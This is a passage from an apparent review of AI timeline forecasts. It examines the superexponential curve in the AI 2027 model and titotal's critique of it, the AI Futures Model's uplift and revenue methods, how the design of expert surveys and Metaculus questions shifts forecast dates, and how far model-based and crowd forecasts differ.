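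His median moved by about a year and a half, less than the 25 months the formula gives. One likely reason is that he didn't use a plain exponential. In his model, later doublings can be quicker than earlier ones, so removing a few of them saves less time.

### Curves that grow faster than exponentially

The model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 gave roughly 40% of its weight to an exponential curve and another 40% to a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

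d × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α.

If the first doubling takes d months and each later doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before, the total time never exceeds d/α, however many doublings there are. With a four-month first doubling and α at 10%, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. Task length grows from one hour to one year of work in 27 months, instead of 44 at a constant doubling time, and reaches ten years only 4 months later.

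A blogger and computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code in 2025 and objected to this curve in particular. With the model's first doubling time of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon, and the equation gives meaningless answers after that. A reader of the forecast changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an automated coder, was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035 because the simulation also included the exponential curve. Since the peak stayed within about a year of publication even when the AI started out able to do almost nothing, it came from the choice of curve and not from the data.

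The curve's makers had also treated the 10% figure as certain, although it largely determined the result. They gave several reasons for expecting growth to accelerate, and titotal disputed them:

- Companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. The makers thought this would tilt the trend upwards, but titotal showed that it points the other way, since shorter delays make progress between release dates look faster than it was.
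- For people, moving from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than moving from one day to two. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which have far fewer tutorials and worked examples of long projects to learn from.
- The horizon had been doubling faster since 2024. This was based on few systems, and a one-off gain or a new, steeper exponential would explain it equally well.

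METR's comparison is also evidence against the curve. For systems released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which, like that curve, reaches infinity at a finite date.

Lifland checked titotal's article for factual errors before publication. He accepted some of the criticisms, including the one about release delays, and agreed to remove that argument. He disagreed with titotal about method. His revised model, from June 2025, allowed for uncertainty in the 10% figure. titotal thought this was an improvement but that most of the objections were still unanswered.

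The AI Futures Project kept a superexponential curve as an option in its December 2025 model, which also lets users choose an exponential or slower one. Its main argument for the superexponential is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Such an AI would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must reach infinity at some point. This is a good reason to doubt that the trend will stay exponential forever, but it doesn't show whether the curve will turn upwards in 2027 or decades later. The 10% figure was a guess about that timing. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues came close to conceding titotal's main point when they listed disagreement over the curve's shape among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons, because it can produce "vastly different predictions".

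### The AI Futures Model

The December 2025 model uses METR's trend to set how much effective compute is needed to fully automate coding, then simulates how quickly a leading company could accumulate it. The AI Futures Project wanted to allow for a shortage of chips, money or energy, which would slow progress, and for AI that speeds up AI research. A plain extrapolation allows for neither, because it assumes that whatever has driven the trend will keep growing at the same rate. Like the Direct Approach, the model runs many simulations with different inputs.

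The same equations run throughout, but the model's makers divide each simulated history into three stages.

The first stage, automating coding, ends with an automated coder. AI systems take over a growing share of a company's programming, which slightly speeds up its research even before the automation is complete. The required time horizon and the shape of horizon growth mainly affect this stage.

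**Automating research taste.** Faster programming makes experiments quicker to set up, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth running. The makers call this skill research taste, which includes choosing directions and learning from results. The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, defined as an AI that matches the best human researcher. How long this takes depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, how quickly it improves, and how much the company gains from faster coding when its computing power for experiments is limited. Some of these quantities are hard to observe. In August 2026, Lifland's median estimate was that the best researchers' taste is worth four times that of the median researcher, up from 3.7 before he saw early results from a new evaluation.

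**Feedback on the pace of research.** Once AI does all the research, it also does the research that improves its own taste. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, but new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. If the gain from taste is larger, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, as in the superexponential curve. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, five doublings take about 3.4 years instead of 5. If ideas become harder to find faster than taste improves, each doubling takes longer than the last, and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

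The results vary widely. With Lifland's inputs, superintelligence followed an automated coder within one year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. Superintelligence here means an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. A later revision made very fast outcomes less common by requiring the simulated company to train a new system before it benefits from better algorithms.

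The *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, while the December model, with its new structure, predicted one in 2032. Most of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The AI Futures Project says that improvements to the model changed its forecast more than new evidence about AI did. A group with the same data but different assumptions about how research works could therefore get a date several years earlier or later.

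### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate the requirement because both the horizon an automated coder needs and the shape of the trend were very uncertain.

Their preferred one uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1. If the gain doubles at a constant rate, the time to an automated coder is

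t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)),

where u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at which coding counts as automated, and d is now the doubling time of the gain. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

The required level is clearer for uplift than for the time horizon. The full model implies a required uplift of 32 times instead of 20, but using 32 delays the date by less than four months. Current uplift is harder to establish. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026, employees' estimates averaged 4 times, which is probably too high. With Kokotajlo's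 other inputs, an uplift of 1.2 times gives spring 2029 and an uplift of 4 times gives autumn 2027.

The doubling time is also partly a judgment. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the gain doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because one new system was unusually far ahead of the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. With a doubling time of three and a half months, his date would be late 2027.

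The other addition uses revenue, because the group found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The group also assumed that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of ECI points. The model can then project revenue from capability rather than from the date, so a slowdown in data-centre construction also slows projected revenue growth. The forecaster still has to guess how much revenue a company would have when coding is automated. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute a company devotes to customers, neither of which measures capability. To allow for such factors, the group assumed that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold a year.

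With Kokotajlo's inputs, the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave similar dates. This made him slightly more confident, since he had chosen the inputs before seeing the results. The agreement is useful evidence that the date doesn't depend on one doubtful measure, but it is weaker than agreement between independent forecasts because the methods share the rest of the model and rely on the same person's guesses. His co-authors used the same model and three methods with their own inputs and adjustments. Lifland and colleagues report that the August medians for an automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

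## How do surveys and forecasting platforms arrive at a date?

The organisers of a crowd forecast decide whom to ask, how to word the question and how to combine the answers into one date. If they want to score the forecasts later, they must also decide what will count as the event. None of these decisions requires a theory of AI progress, but any of them can move the date by years.

### Who answers

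For the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They found email addresses for about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those whose addresses worked. The team offered everyone $50 because doing so had substantially raised the response rate in a trial. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to take part. The 2024 survey used much the same method and had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

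A 15% response rate is normal for an expert survey of this size, but it could still bias the results. The team looked up the backgrounds of people who had not replied and found that those with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average. Respondents in that group expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than everyone else, so the group's low response rate made the published date slightly too late. The team can only run such checks on traits it can look up, and nobody knows what dates the other 85% would have given. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. If optimists are more likely to go into AI, even a 100% response rate would not correct for this.

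AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) used a survey that was open to anyone. According to Epoch AI, most of the 421 forecasters found it through AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter. About three quarters reported some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of all the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Under the same definition of HLMI, the corresponding date in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 2047.

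Some of that 17-year gap may be due to timing. The AI Digest survey was a little over a year later, and AI Impacts' date had moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. But in 2026 LEAP's experts still gave 2050 for an easier milestone, so who was surveyed probably matters more. People who follow a newsletter about rapid AI progress are likely to expect faster progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute chose LEAP's members for their standing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first long report on the project, covers computer scientists, economists and technologists as well as the general public. At its launch the panel had more than 300 experts, over a third of them in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute questions the same people every month so it can distinguish changes of opinion from changes in the sample. When it repeated a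 question about AI's effect on society after nine months, it compared each person's two answers for the 264 experts and superforecasters who had responded both times.

The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent June to October 2022 making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. According to the discussion under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts willing to join such a project were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so to arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

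Metaculus lets anyone forecast. About 1,900 people have answered its main AGI question, and they can change their forecasts whenever they like. The site's headline figure is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so it can shift within days of news. It represents only the people who chose to forecast on that question.

### How the wording moves the date

The 2023 AI Impacts survey produced a date of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. They assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the gap. The warm-up questions about particular occupations may be one cause, because one of them asked respondents to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. That draws attention to the hardest case, whereas someone asked about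 "every task" may picture a typical one.

The team also asked for forecasts in two forms. Half of the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the number of years, while the other half received numbers of years and filled in the probabilities. For HLMI, the first group's pooled forecast reached 50% after 17 years (2040) and the second group's after 34 years (2057). The published date of 2047 weights the two groups equally. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate.

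The same inconsistency is visible in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated. Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years, but those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of only 30%. Anchoring is a plausible explanation, since listing 10, 20 and 40 years on the form can make those seem like sensible periods to think about. The other questions used 50 years instead of 40. This mismatch began as a mistake in earlier surveys, and the team kept it so that its results would stay comparable with theirs.

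The largest known framing effect of this kind is in estimates of risk rather than dates. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When it asked another group for the odds as "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. AI researchers are more used to numbers and probably less suggestible, but nobody has repeated the test on them at that scale.

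Information shown beside a question also affects people's forecasts. The AI Digest form showed the best score so far on each benchmark. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was much higher among people who answered after the announcement than among those who answered before it. The survey's final figure combines both groups.

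Some of this movement is reasonable, because o3 was real evidence. The effect of asking about tasks rather than occupations is harder to justify, and it changes how to interpret a survey date. Adamczewski says a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable, since some of the apparent disagreement between experts comes from differences in how the question was asked.

### From three answers to one curve

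The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each respondent's three answers has only two adjustable numbers. That is enough to match two points exactly but not, in general, three. The team therefore chose the curve with the smallest value of

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²,

where the p's are the respondent's probabilities and the q's are the curve's probabilities at the same dates.

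Adamczewski objected to both the curve and the formula. In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The formula treats that as no worse than moving 50% to 60%, because both are differences of about 0.1. But the curve cut the respondent's chance that the event would take longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. When he replaced them with flexible curves that pass through all three points, the pooled forecast hardly changed. Most of the original fits had been acceptable, though he was still a little surprised that the bad ones mattered so little.

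The method of pooling answers had a much larger effect. Suppose three people give 5%, 10% and 90% for 2050. The median is 10%, but the average, which the original team used, is 35%, which isn't close to anyone's answer. The average has the same problem in the survey itself, where Adamczewski found one big cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100% for the full automation of labour by 2100.

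Averaging the years instead would be worse, because some respondents wrote "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years, and the median was 70.

Adamczewski's own version takes the median and gives the task and occupation questions equal weight, treating them as two ways of asking the same thing. The table compares it with his rerun of the original method, which gives 2110 for occupations rather than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.

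| Version | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2843 date comes from averaging respondents' probabilities. A minority give full automation almost no chance even centuries from now, which keeps the average below 80% long past the dates by which most respondents consider it nearly certain. How extreme that minority is doesn't affect the median, so the median curve starts rising later and then climbs faster.

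Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, so 2073 should not be read as a correction of 2047. He chose the median partly for convenience, because it gives the same result whether one pools years or probabilities. He was more confident about combining the two questions. Six of the seven articles he found that cited either result gave only the date for tasks, so in practice the earlier date had become the survey's headline result. He would prefer people to quote two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and to mention the spread of responses. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

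### What will count as the event

The AI Impacts survey can let respondents decide for themselves what "every task" means, because no one will judge whether their answers were right. Metaculus scores its forecasters, so it has to define such terms in its questions.

Its weaker AGI question requires a single system to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award. The same system must also score 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, beat three quarters of students on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The stronger question requires passing a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, having a robot assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, averaging 90% on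 exam questions from many subjects, and scoring 90% on programming problems like those in job interviews.

Neither list of criteria includes doing a job. A system could pass every test on the stronger list and still be unable to run a project for a month, and neither list covers the system's cost or whether anyone uses it. The criteria can also be too strict. By the end of 2025, the best systems solved about 40% of FrontierMath, whose problems are much harder than any school exam, yet the weaker question was still open in 2026, with a median forecast of September 2027. The remaining obstacles include an old video game and a chatbot contest that no longer takes place. Forecasters have to estimate both when a system could pass those tests and when someone will bother to run them.

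Metaculus also specifies in both titles that the system must be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so an AGI that a company built and used in secret would not resolve either question.

In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, a majority of future panelists will decide whether AGI exists, instead of a fixed test. Their one fixed standard is that the AI has to outperform professionals as they performed in 2025. This method can handle ideas that no benchmark captures, but panelists have to forecast each other's judgments as well as AI progress. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will argue about it for five years should answer 2040.

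The method also led to a reporting error. In one of its first surveys, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would pick each description in December 2030 as the closest to reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported in November 2025 as a 23% chance of that scenario. Readers objected that the closest of three descriptions might still be inaccurate. The rapid one included new cancer cures and novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and a panelist might choose it even if neither had appeared.

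Their second, more basic objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23%. So would an expert who saw a 23% chance that everybody would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. The blogger titotal published a full analysis of the mistake, and within weeks the institute had rewritten the finding. It now reads that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that rapid progress is the closest match. The AGI question doesn't have this flaw, because respondents estimate the probability that agreement will pass 50%.

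### Rewards for a forecast about 2050

AI Impacts pays survey respondents $50 regardless of their answers. A scoring rule such as the Brier score gives people a reason to be careful and honest, but only if they expect to receive the score. Even a guaranteed prize loses most of its present value if it is decades away. At 5% interest, $100 paid in 2050 is worth about $31 in 2026. Metaculus forecasters mostly compete for points and leaderboard rank, and they too must wait decades for their points on a question that stays open that long.

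LEAP and AI Digest deal with this by also asking about the near future. In the same survey as the AGI question, LEAP's panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The institute can then check which panelists are accurate and what those panelists believe about AGI. AI Digest's forecasters knew that most of their answers would be scored within about a year.

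The XPT's organisers tried to reward long-range forecasts using things they could measure immediately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and who accurately predicted what the other participants would forecast. The hope is that people who do these things well are also more reliable about the long run. This approach can fail because knowing exactly what other participants think about AI may not teach a forecaster anything about AI itself.

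The bonus for persuasion changed few minds. Some participants blamed the format, which relied on written comments between mostly anonymous team members. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a forecast and then often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details were no longer fresh in memory. It is still unknown whether the other bonus identified good forecasters. The institute plans to compare the same people's accuracy on questions resolving in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

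## How far apart are the forecasts, and in which direction?

In January 2023, judgment-based forecasts put advanced AI about 44 years sooner than model-based forecasts did. For its review, Epoch AI gathered five forecasts of each kind, all for transformative AI or AGI. Eight of its staff weighted each model-based forecast by how likely they thought the model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and each judgment-based forecast by how likely they thought the person or group was to be well calibrated on this subject.

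| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Models* | | | |
| Biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **Models pooled** | 27% | 2089 | |
| *Judgments* | | | |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
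| Metaculus | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky's personal forecast | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| **Judgments pooled** | 57% | 2045 | |

The phase transitions model forecasts the next change to a much better mode of production from the number of times the economy doubled between earlier changes. The insights-based model estimates what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and assumes the rest will come at a steady rate. The emulation model forecasts when someone could scan a whole human brain and run it on a computer.

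Epoch AI pooled the models' forecasts by taking a weighted average of their probabilities (a linear pool), because each model starts from different assumptions. It pooled the judgments by averaging their log-odds (a logarithmic pool), which it considered the better practice for people who have each weighed all the evidence. This difference in method doesn't explain the gap, because a logarithmic pool of the review's model figures would move the models' median later, from 2089 to just before 2100. The pooled probabilities would be 24% by 2050 and about 51% by 2100.

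The weights matter more. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. The models give a 41% chance by 2050 with the first person's weights and 16% with the second's. Both are still well below the 57% from the pooled judgments.

The late model date came mostly from the outside-view models. Semi-informative priors, phase transitions and the insights-based model together had nearly half the weight, and none gave more than a 21% chance by 2100. Biological anchors alone had a median of 2052, seven years earlier than the AI Impacts survey. Epoch AI also affected the comparison by leaving out forecasts with little published explanation, including Kokotajlo's. Two of its five judgments came from individuals instead of crowds, but removing them hardly changes the result, since the three crowds alone give about 59% by 2050.

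The forecasts also covered different events. Samotsvety's eight forecasters predicted when a system could pass a Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts, while Cotra's model estimated when AI would transform the economy. Some of the 44-year gap may therefore come from the different milestones rather than the different methods.

### The forecasts in 2026

By late 2026, the best-known model-based forecasts gave earlier dates than any of the main crowd forecasts of a comparable milestone. The ranges in brackets cover the middle half of each distribution.

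| Source and date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Probably during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
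| Metaculus, late October | Weakly general AI: one system passes a Turing test, a pronoun test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) |
| Metaculus, late October | General AI: one system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, exam and programming tests, and has a robot assemble a model car | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
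| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May, superforecasters | AGI: a commercial system beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the human cost | 2047, if most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May, experts | The same | 2050 (2039 to 2065), on the same condition |

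The lower end of the range for weakly general AI is 23 September 2026, which had already passed when Metaculus displayed it. Some forecasters may have thought an existing system could meet the criteria but nobody had yet run the tests. Others may not have updated their forecasts.

Most of these rows are not closely comparable. A superhuman AI researcher could exist while AI still did badly at law or accounting, and neither of the systems defined in the Metaculus questions has to do a job. TED-AI and LEAP's AGI are the closest match because both cover nearly all paid mental work.

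### What remains when the questions are similar

Lifland and colleagues gave a range of probabilities for TED-AI before 2028. The middle of that range is 50%, which would put the median at about the start of 2028. LEAP's expert median is 22 years later. Several differences between the two forecasts account for part of the gap.

The experts answered in April and May, before much of the evidence behind the November forecast existed. Around the same time, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Lifland's median forecast for an automated coder was mid-2030. If TED-AI took another two years, which is only a guess, his date for it would have been about 2032, 18 years before LEAP's.

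LEAP's definition of AGI also requires that the system be on sale at or below a set price and that most of the panel agree it qualifies. Allowing three years for all of this leaves a gap of 15 years.

The forecasts also treat non-technical delays, such as regulation or war, differently. In August, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their dates assume progress as fast as technically feasible. Their published documents had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. LEAP's experts were free to allow for them. If such delays account for up to five years of the gap, the remaining gap is 10 to 15 years, or roughly half to two thirds of the original.

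This estimate may be too low, because TED-AI has to match top experts, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, as LEAP's AGI must. However, a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the LEAP milestone as outperforming "top human performance" on most non-physical work. Panelists who used that definition were forecasting a milestone very close to TED-AI.

The disagreement looks larger when expressed as probabilities. LEAP's median answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, after allowing for the chance that it never arrives this century. Even if that 20% were spread evenly over the years from 2026, only two or three percentage points would fall before 2028. Lifland and colleagues gave 35–65% for the same period. Allowing for sales, prices or a panel vote could not plausibly close that gap.

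LEAP also asked when an AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success, on METR's measure, a question that needs no such adjustments. The longest time horizon on this measure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Extending METR's trend from there gives February 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, and September 2027 if it doubles every seven. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

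On this question, the experts were about three years later than the trend, not 22. But three years is a large difference for an event less than 18 months away on the trend. Their median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, almost exactly what a seven-month doubling time gives. Going from there to eight hours takes only another 1.2 doublings, so a date of 2030 implies that each doubling would then take two and a half to three years. The two medians may come from different people, and some experts may have doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon. Even so, the experts seem to have accepted the trend for the next few months and expected it to slow sharply afterwards.

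### How each side has moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 between the summer of 2024 and April 2025. The project's December 2025 model then put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. The April 2026 update moved the group's TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. In August, Kokotajlo still gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November all six authors thought it likely in 2027.

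Metaculus forecasts have followed a similar path. Epoch AI recorded the site's median for AGI as 2039 in October 2022, when 314 people had forecast. The later figures below are for its stronger AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half | Years until the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 5 |
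| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | 8 |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | 7 |
| Late October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 4 |

According to Metaculus' October figures, the median moved more than three years later during 2025. It had barely changed by the following June, when it stood at February 2033, but it then moved more than two years earlier in about four months. Most of that change happened before METR published its November report, so it can't be a response to the report. Metaculus forecasters and the modellers probably reacted to the same new AI systems, and many of the forecasters presumably read the modellers' work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts would be.

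Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

LEAP's panel has changed its forecast much less, although the repeated question was about AI's impact, not the date of AGI. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, LEAP asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, while electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

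Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's rose by 0.07, to 7.25. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, which brought them closer to the experts. Over the nine months, the level superforecasters most often considered most likely changed from technology of the decade to technology of the century. Individual answers moved in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

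Experts now give, on average, a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, while the panel's median answers imply a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't directly comparable, but many experts may think that AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI. Experts who forecast a late AGI date don't necessarily expect AI to have little effect.

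In 2023, the leading compute-based model's forecast was 13 years later than Metaculus's and 7 years earlier than the AI Impacts survey's. At the end of 2026, the best-known model-based forecast of broad ability is almost three years earlier than Metaculus's and 22 years earlier than that of LEAP's experts. Model-based forecasts have therefore gone from later than Metaculus's to earlier. They were already earlier than the surveyed experts' forecasts, and that gap has grown. The milestones differ between the two years, so the comparison is rough.

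The reversal also depends on which models people cite. People now rarely discuss the outside-view models that made the 2023 average so late, but those models' calculations haven't produced earlier dates.

### Crowds against crowds

Some of the largest differences in 2026 are between crowds. Metaculus' date for general AI is about 17 years earlier than the LEAP superforecasters' date for AGI, and 20 years earlier than LEAP's experts'. Those gaps are nearly as wide as the 22 years between LEAP's experts and the modellers. Sarma and colleagues group prediction markets with compute-based models because both had central estimates in the 2030s, while the largest expert survey gave 2047.

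Differences in definitions explain some of this, but the same pattern appears between surveys with nearly identical milestones. For example, AI Digest's forecasters and the 2023 AI Impacts survey are 17 years apart. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the AI Digest survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated research leads to a surge in abilities. Many of the survey's forecasters probably share the modellers' main assumptions.

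LEAP's groups show that forecasting skill doesn't produce a single crowd view either. The superforecasters and experts were three years apart on AGI and two years apart on the eight-hour horizon, and the public was seven years later than the experts on the horizon question. Everyone was forecasting the same measurement at the same time on that question, yet the groups' forecasts spanned nine years, three times the gap between the experts and the trend.

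## Where does the disagreement come from?

Someone who disagrees with a model's date may doubt the model's inputs or the way it turns them into a date. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute and the researcher Rose Hadshar separated the two by replacing some of the inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach model with participants' forecasts from the XPT, the institute's 2022 tournament. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

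### Crowd forecasts inside the models

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives these results. The ranges are 80% intervals for Epoch AI and 90% intervals for the XPT groups.

| | Epoch AI | XPT experts | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms, in orders of magnitude | 0.21–0.65 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.09–0.20 |
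| Starting cost of the largest run | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| **Model's output** | | | |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 74% | 66% |

Changing only these inputs moved the median 16 years later for the experts and 29 years later for the superforecasters. Spending growth had the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic progress, and the starting cost made very little difference. The XPT ranges for spending growth don't overlap with Epoch AI's. Spending grows about 110-fold in ten years at 60% a year, which is near the middle of Epoch AI's range, but little more than doubles at the superforecasters' rate.

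Epoch AI extrapolated its growth rates from past trends, so the XPT forecasters were predicting a sharp slowdown. They also had less information, because the tournament closed in October 2022, while Epoch AI used an analysis of algorithms from that December and a 2023 estimate of GPT-4's training cost. Some of the 16- or 29-year gap may therefore come from when the forecasts were made.

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reports the same test on Cotra's model. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's model. At that rate, the largest run in 2050 would cost about $300 million. They also expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 20% chance of transformative AI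 by 2050 and 35% by 2070. Cotra's inputs gave 46% by 2050. The model's median date for transformative AI moved to around 2090 with the superforecasters' inputs.

The estimates of hardware prices differed partly because the institute had asked about the retail price of a chip, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get and for efficiency gains specific to machine learning.

The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. They expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years, while she assumed two to three and a half years. Epoch AI used a historical trend of about nine months, so the superforecasters' estimate fell between those of the two sets of modellers. The halving time also had little effect in Cotra's model. When Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time to 2.7 years, the results barely changed,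 probably because the model limits how much algorithms can improve in total.

Neither test covers how much computation transformative AI requires, because the tournament had no question about it. Hadshar points out that Cotra's model is very sensitive to this requirement. If the requirement is low enough, the model gives an early date even with the superforecasters' slow growth rates.

### From 76% to 4%

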